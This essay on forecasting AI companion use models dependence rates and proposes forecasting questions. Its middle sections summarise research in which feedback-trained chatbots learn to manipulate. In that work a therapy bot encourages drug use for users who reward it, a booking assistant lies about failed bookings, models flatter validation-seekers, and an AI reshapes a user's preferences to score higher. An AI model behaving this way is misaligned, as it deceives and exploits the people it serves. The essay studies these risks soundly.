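Suppose that 50 million people use chatbots for company, that 0.1% of them become dependent each month, and that 5% of dependent people recover each month. There are 50,000 new cases a month, and the total settles at 50,000 ÷ 0.05 = 1 million. (The exact figure is about 980,000, because people who are already dependent can't become dependent again.)

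The result is as sensitive to recovery as it is to onset:

| Monthly recovery | Average length of dependence | Number dependent after two years | Eventual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 months | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 5% | 20 months | 710,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 100 months | 1.07 million | 5 million |

After two years, the numbers of dependent users at 5% and 1% recovery are still fairly close, although the number at 1% will eventually be five times as large. Early counts are therefore a poor way to detect a problem that builds slowly.

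A count at a single moment doesn't help much either, because it shows only the ratio of onset to recovery. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment to ChatGPT would fit monthly onset of 0.0075% with 5% monthly recovery, or monthly onset of 0.0015% with 1% monthly recovery. In the second case, a fifth as many people become attached each month, but they stay attached five times as long on average, for years.

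Hardly anyone has measured recovery from dependence on AI. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google researchers, notes that controlled trials typically last weeks and that companies own most of the long-term records of real conversations. The closest evidence comes from studies of older habits. *Natural course of behavioral addictions* (Konkolÿ Thege, Woodin and colleagues, 2015) tracked six excessive behaviours, including online chatting and video gaming, over five years because such research was scarce. *Natural recovery and gaming disorder* (Jin, Adamkovič and colleagues, 2026) reports that people commonly seem to get over gaming problems without treatment. Its own study follows people who had already recovered, so it can help explain how recovery happens but can't give a recovery rate.

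Gaming may also be a poor guide to companions. A player can finish a game or grow bored with it, while a companion remembers its user and can be their main confidant. If someone deletes Replika and starts confiding in ChatGPT, Replika's maker would record a lost user, but the person hasn't recovered from their dependence.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as dependence on AI. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of studies of problematic AI use, found that some treated dependence as an emotional bond, while another used a model of behavioural addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of what happens when people lose AI companions, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish that emotional dependency on them is a clinical disorder. A forecaster who takes an onset rate from one study and a recovery rate from another may be combining two different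 conditions.

Leaving out companion use could matter much more for forecasts of dependence than it did for public opinion. Suppose another 850 million people use chatbots only for other purposes and become dependent at a hundredth of the rate of people who use them for company, with the same 5% recovery. They would add 170,000 cases. Companion users would then be under 6% of all users but about 85% of those who are dependent. The factor of a hundred is a guess. If both groups became dependent at the same rate, companion users would make up the same share of dependent users as of all users, and there would be no need to forecast them separately.

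### Preferences that the AI can change

Developers usually train AI to satisfy people's preferences. That is a reasonable goal if the preferences are fixed, but an AI that can change them has another way to score well, which is to make people easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. In their model an AI acts in a series of steps, and the user's state of mind at each step determines how good the action was. One natural goal is to maximise the total:

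*r*(*a*₁, *θ*₁) + *r*(*a*₂, *θ*₂) + … + *r*(*a*ₙ, *θ*ₙ)

Here *a* is the AI's action at each step, *θ* is the user's state of mind, including his preferences, and *r* is the score he would give. The problem is that the AI's first action, *a*₁, can change the user's state of mind at the next step, *θ*₂.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one he is shown −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each one after that +100. If doing nothing scores zero, converting Bob breaks even after two steps (−100 + 100) and is ahead after three. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, and he will end up satisfied.

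The obvious remedies also have problems. An AI that uses only people's original preferences will leave Bob alone, but it will also keep someone who starts out as a conspiracy theorist from ever changing his mind. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob but could encourage clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each either invites unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The strictest goal allows the AI to influence people only if every version of them would prefer the result to having no AI, so the AI would do nothing in Bob's case.

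Companion chatbots fit this model well, because a long relationship gives a developer time to profit from changing what a user wants. A user who comes to prefer the chatbot to friends will be easier to retain and may rate it more highly. The model shows that training can reward such a change, but not how often chatbots will cause one.

### Learning, drift and endorsement

People can change what they choose without changing what they value. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The AI had also been more supportive than people expected. They may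 have wanted support all along and learned where to find it, which wouldn't be value drift.

Shi and colleagues also analysed the month-long ChatGPT trial that Fang and colleagues ran. Among people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT, the share who would choose to talk to a human about personal issues fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those who discussed non-personal topics, it fell from 83.1% to 81.6%. Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence by comparison with how preferences would have changed without it. The non-personal group only approximates that baseline, because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, but the comparison suggests that personal conversation accounted for about 9 percentage points of the fall. People in the personal group may have learned that ChatGPT was useful or come to care less about being understood by a human, but the survey results don't show which.

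A change also has to last to count as drift. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found did not last, at least after one conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a longer-lasting effect when a chatbot was secretly trying to change people's moral judgements. Participants rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Only 53 people took part, and they rated the same scenarios each time. The lower ratings also may not reflect a change in values, since someone can decide that one manager's favouritism was forgivable without caring any less about fairness.

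Some lasting changes are welcome. A shy woman might practise disagreeing with a chatbot because she wants to become more assertive, and a year later value frankness more than she used to. Her values have drifted, but she wanted the change beforehand and is glad of it now. Approval afterwards isn't enough, because Bob approves too. A forecast of harmful drift should count lasting changes that people would have rejected beforehand, which requires asking them what they want before they start using the chatbot.

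### What training on feedback can produce

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training leads chatbots to exploit people. They repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and some rated it highly if it encouraged them, which it learned to do. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

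Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. Filtering out harmful examples helped in some settings but caused new harm in others. After filtering, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying but began to talk people out of travelling. Williams and colleagues did not use real users, who might be harder to read or less willing to reward bad advice.

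Later work suggests that the chatbot targets users who want validation only if it can tell who they are. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training made the model side with these posters 3 to 4 points more often. Asking it to be honest did not measurably reduce this effect. When the researchers instead told the model during training what each user wanted, it sided with validation-seekers almost every time and became stricter with most others.

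Both results affect the manipulation forecast. A chatbot with no information about what its users want may shift all of them slightly in the same direction, which would show up in the average. If it has that information, it may severely affect a few people while the average hardly changes. Companion chatbots are probably closer to the second case because users confide in them and many of these chatbots store what users say, though neither experiment tested this.

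### Culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends value drift from individuals to societies. It argues that people could gradually lose control of their economy, culture and governments without any AI seizing power. In its account, beliefs and customs compete to spread, some by helping people and some by exploiting them, but until now all have needed people to carry them. A custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with that community, which limited the damage.

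AI could weaken this limit because it can produce and spread culture itself. Companionship is one of the main ways this could happen. Most people can't get unlimited affection and patience from other people, and AI can supply both cheaply. Society has also had little time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness it slowly acquired towards spam and social media. In the milder version of the future they describe, AIs take over many roles as colleagues, therapists and romantic partners. They don't think this is obviously bad in itself, but people would be less able to steer their culture away from harmful ideas.

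Sharma and colleagues connect this to individual conversations. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI alone. If those teams do better work but express values that their human members don't really hold, the culture could drift even though a person approved everything.

The argument shows why a forecaster might care about companion use that harms nobody directly, but it doesn't supply a rate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also depend on how quickly the antibodies develop, which is much like the missing recovery rate for dependence. Twice as many Americans think chatbots hurt lonely people as think they help them, which suggests some wariness already. Kulveit and colleagues also expect network effects to make AI harder to avoid. That seems plausible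 for news and entertainment, but less so for companions, which don't become more useful when one's friends have them too.

### Companionship as a by-product

A sceptic could reply that forecasters don't need to predict companionship separately, because it is a by-product of general capability. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted how people would use AI from what it would be able to do, and he did rather well. Shi and colleagues also cite an analysis of a Reddit forum on AI companionship, which found that most users had come to it unintentionally while using products such as ChatGPT, without needing a separate technology.

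This is a good argument against forecasting a date when AI companionship will "arrive". It also applies to forecasting adoption if companion use stays a roughly constant share of all chatbot use, because forecasters can then multiply total chatbot use by that share.

Forecasting from capability fails for influence. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained versions of the same model, changing only the mix of simulated users, yet the versions differed greatly in how readily they took a user's side. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o but less sycophantic. Capability helps determine how many people could use a chatbot for company, but how companies train it, what it costs, and what the law allows also affect the onset of dependence and recovery from it.

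### Three better questions

Good forecasting questions would ask for the numbers that these models lack. They would also specify the wording and the measurement in advance. The Metaculus question on romantic companions did not do this, and it resolved as "Ambiguous". Nor did the expert panel's question, whose answer may depend on which poll the organisers use. The three questions below ask about exposure to manipulation, recovery from dependence, and whether a change in preference lasts.

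*In January 2028, what percentage of goodbyes to popular companion apps will get a reply that pressures the user to stay?* Testers would repeat the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues on the five companion apps with the most US downloads in the last quarter of 2027, according to Sensor Tower. They would say goodbye to each app 200 times, each time after four rounds of conversation. Two people would classify each reply using the original study's categories of tactics, without knowing which app produced it, and a third would settle disagreements. By March 31, 2028, the organisers would publish the answer, which is the percentage of all 1,000 replies that use any of the tactics. This would measure users' exposure to the tactics rather than the effect on them, but it wouldn't require any company's cooperation.

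*Of US adults who are dependent on a chatbot for company in January 2028, what percentage will still be dependent in January 2029?* A polling organisation with a randomly recruited panel would find at least 200 people who say that they have tried and failed to cut down in the past three months, and that the habit has displaced time with other people or other activities. It would ask twice, a week apart, and include only people who meet both conditions each time, because a careless yes at the start could look like recovery a year later. The answer is the percentage who still meet both conditions among those it reaches after a year, and the question is void if it reaches fewer than 150. About 54% would still be dependent if 5% recovered each month, and about 89% if 1% did. The margin of error for 150 people is roughly 8 points, small enough to distinguish these outcomes easily. People who are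 badly affected may be harder to reach, which would make recovery look faster than it is.

*Six months after a month of personal conversations with a chatbot, how much less likely will people be to choose a human for talking about personal issues?* The question would use the survey item from Shi and colleagues and compare people randomly assigned to discuss personal or non-personal topics. The answer is the difference between the groups, in percentage points, in the first preregistered trial with at least 2,000 participants to report a six-month follow-up by December 31, 2029. If no such trial appears, the question is void. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so the trial could only just detect a lasting difference half as large as the 9 points that Shi and colleagues found at the end of the month. The researchers should also ask everyone at the start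 whether they would be glad to end up preferring a chatbot, and report the result separately for people who said no.
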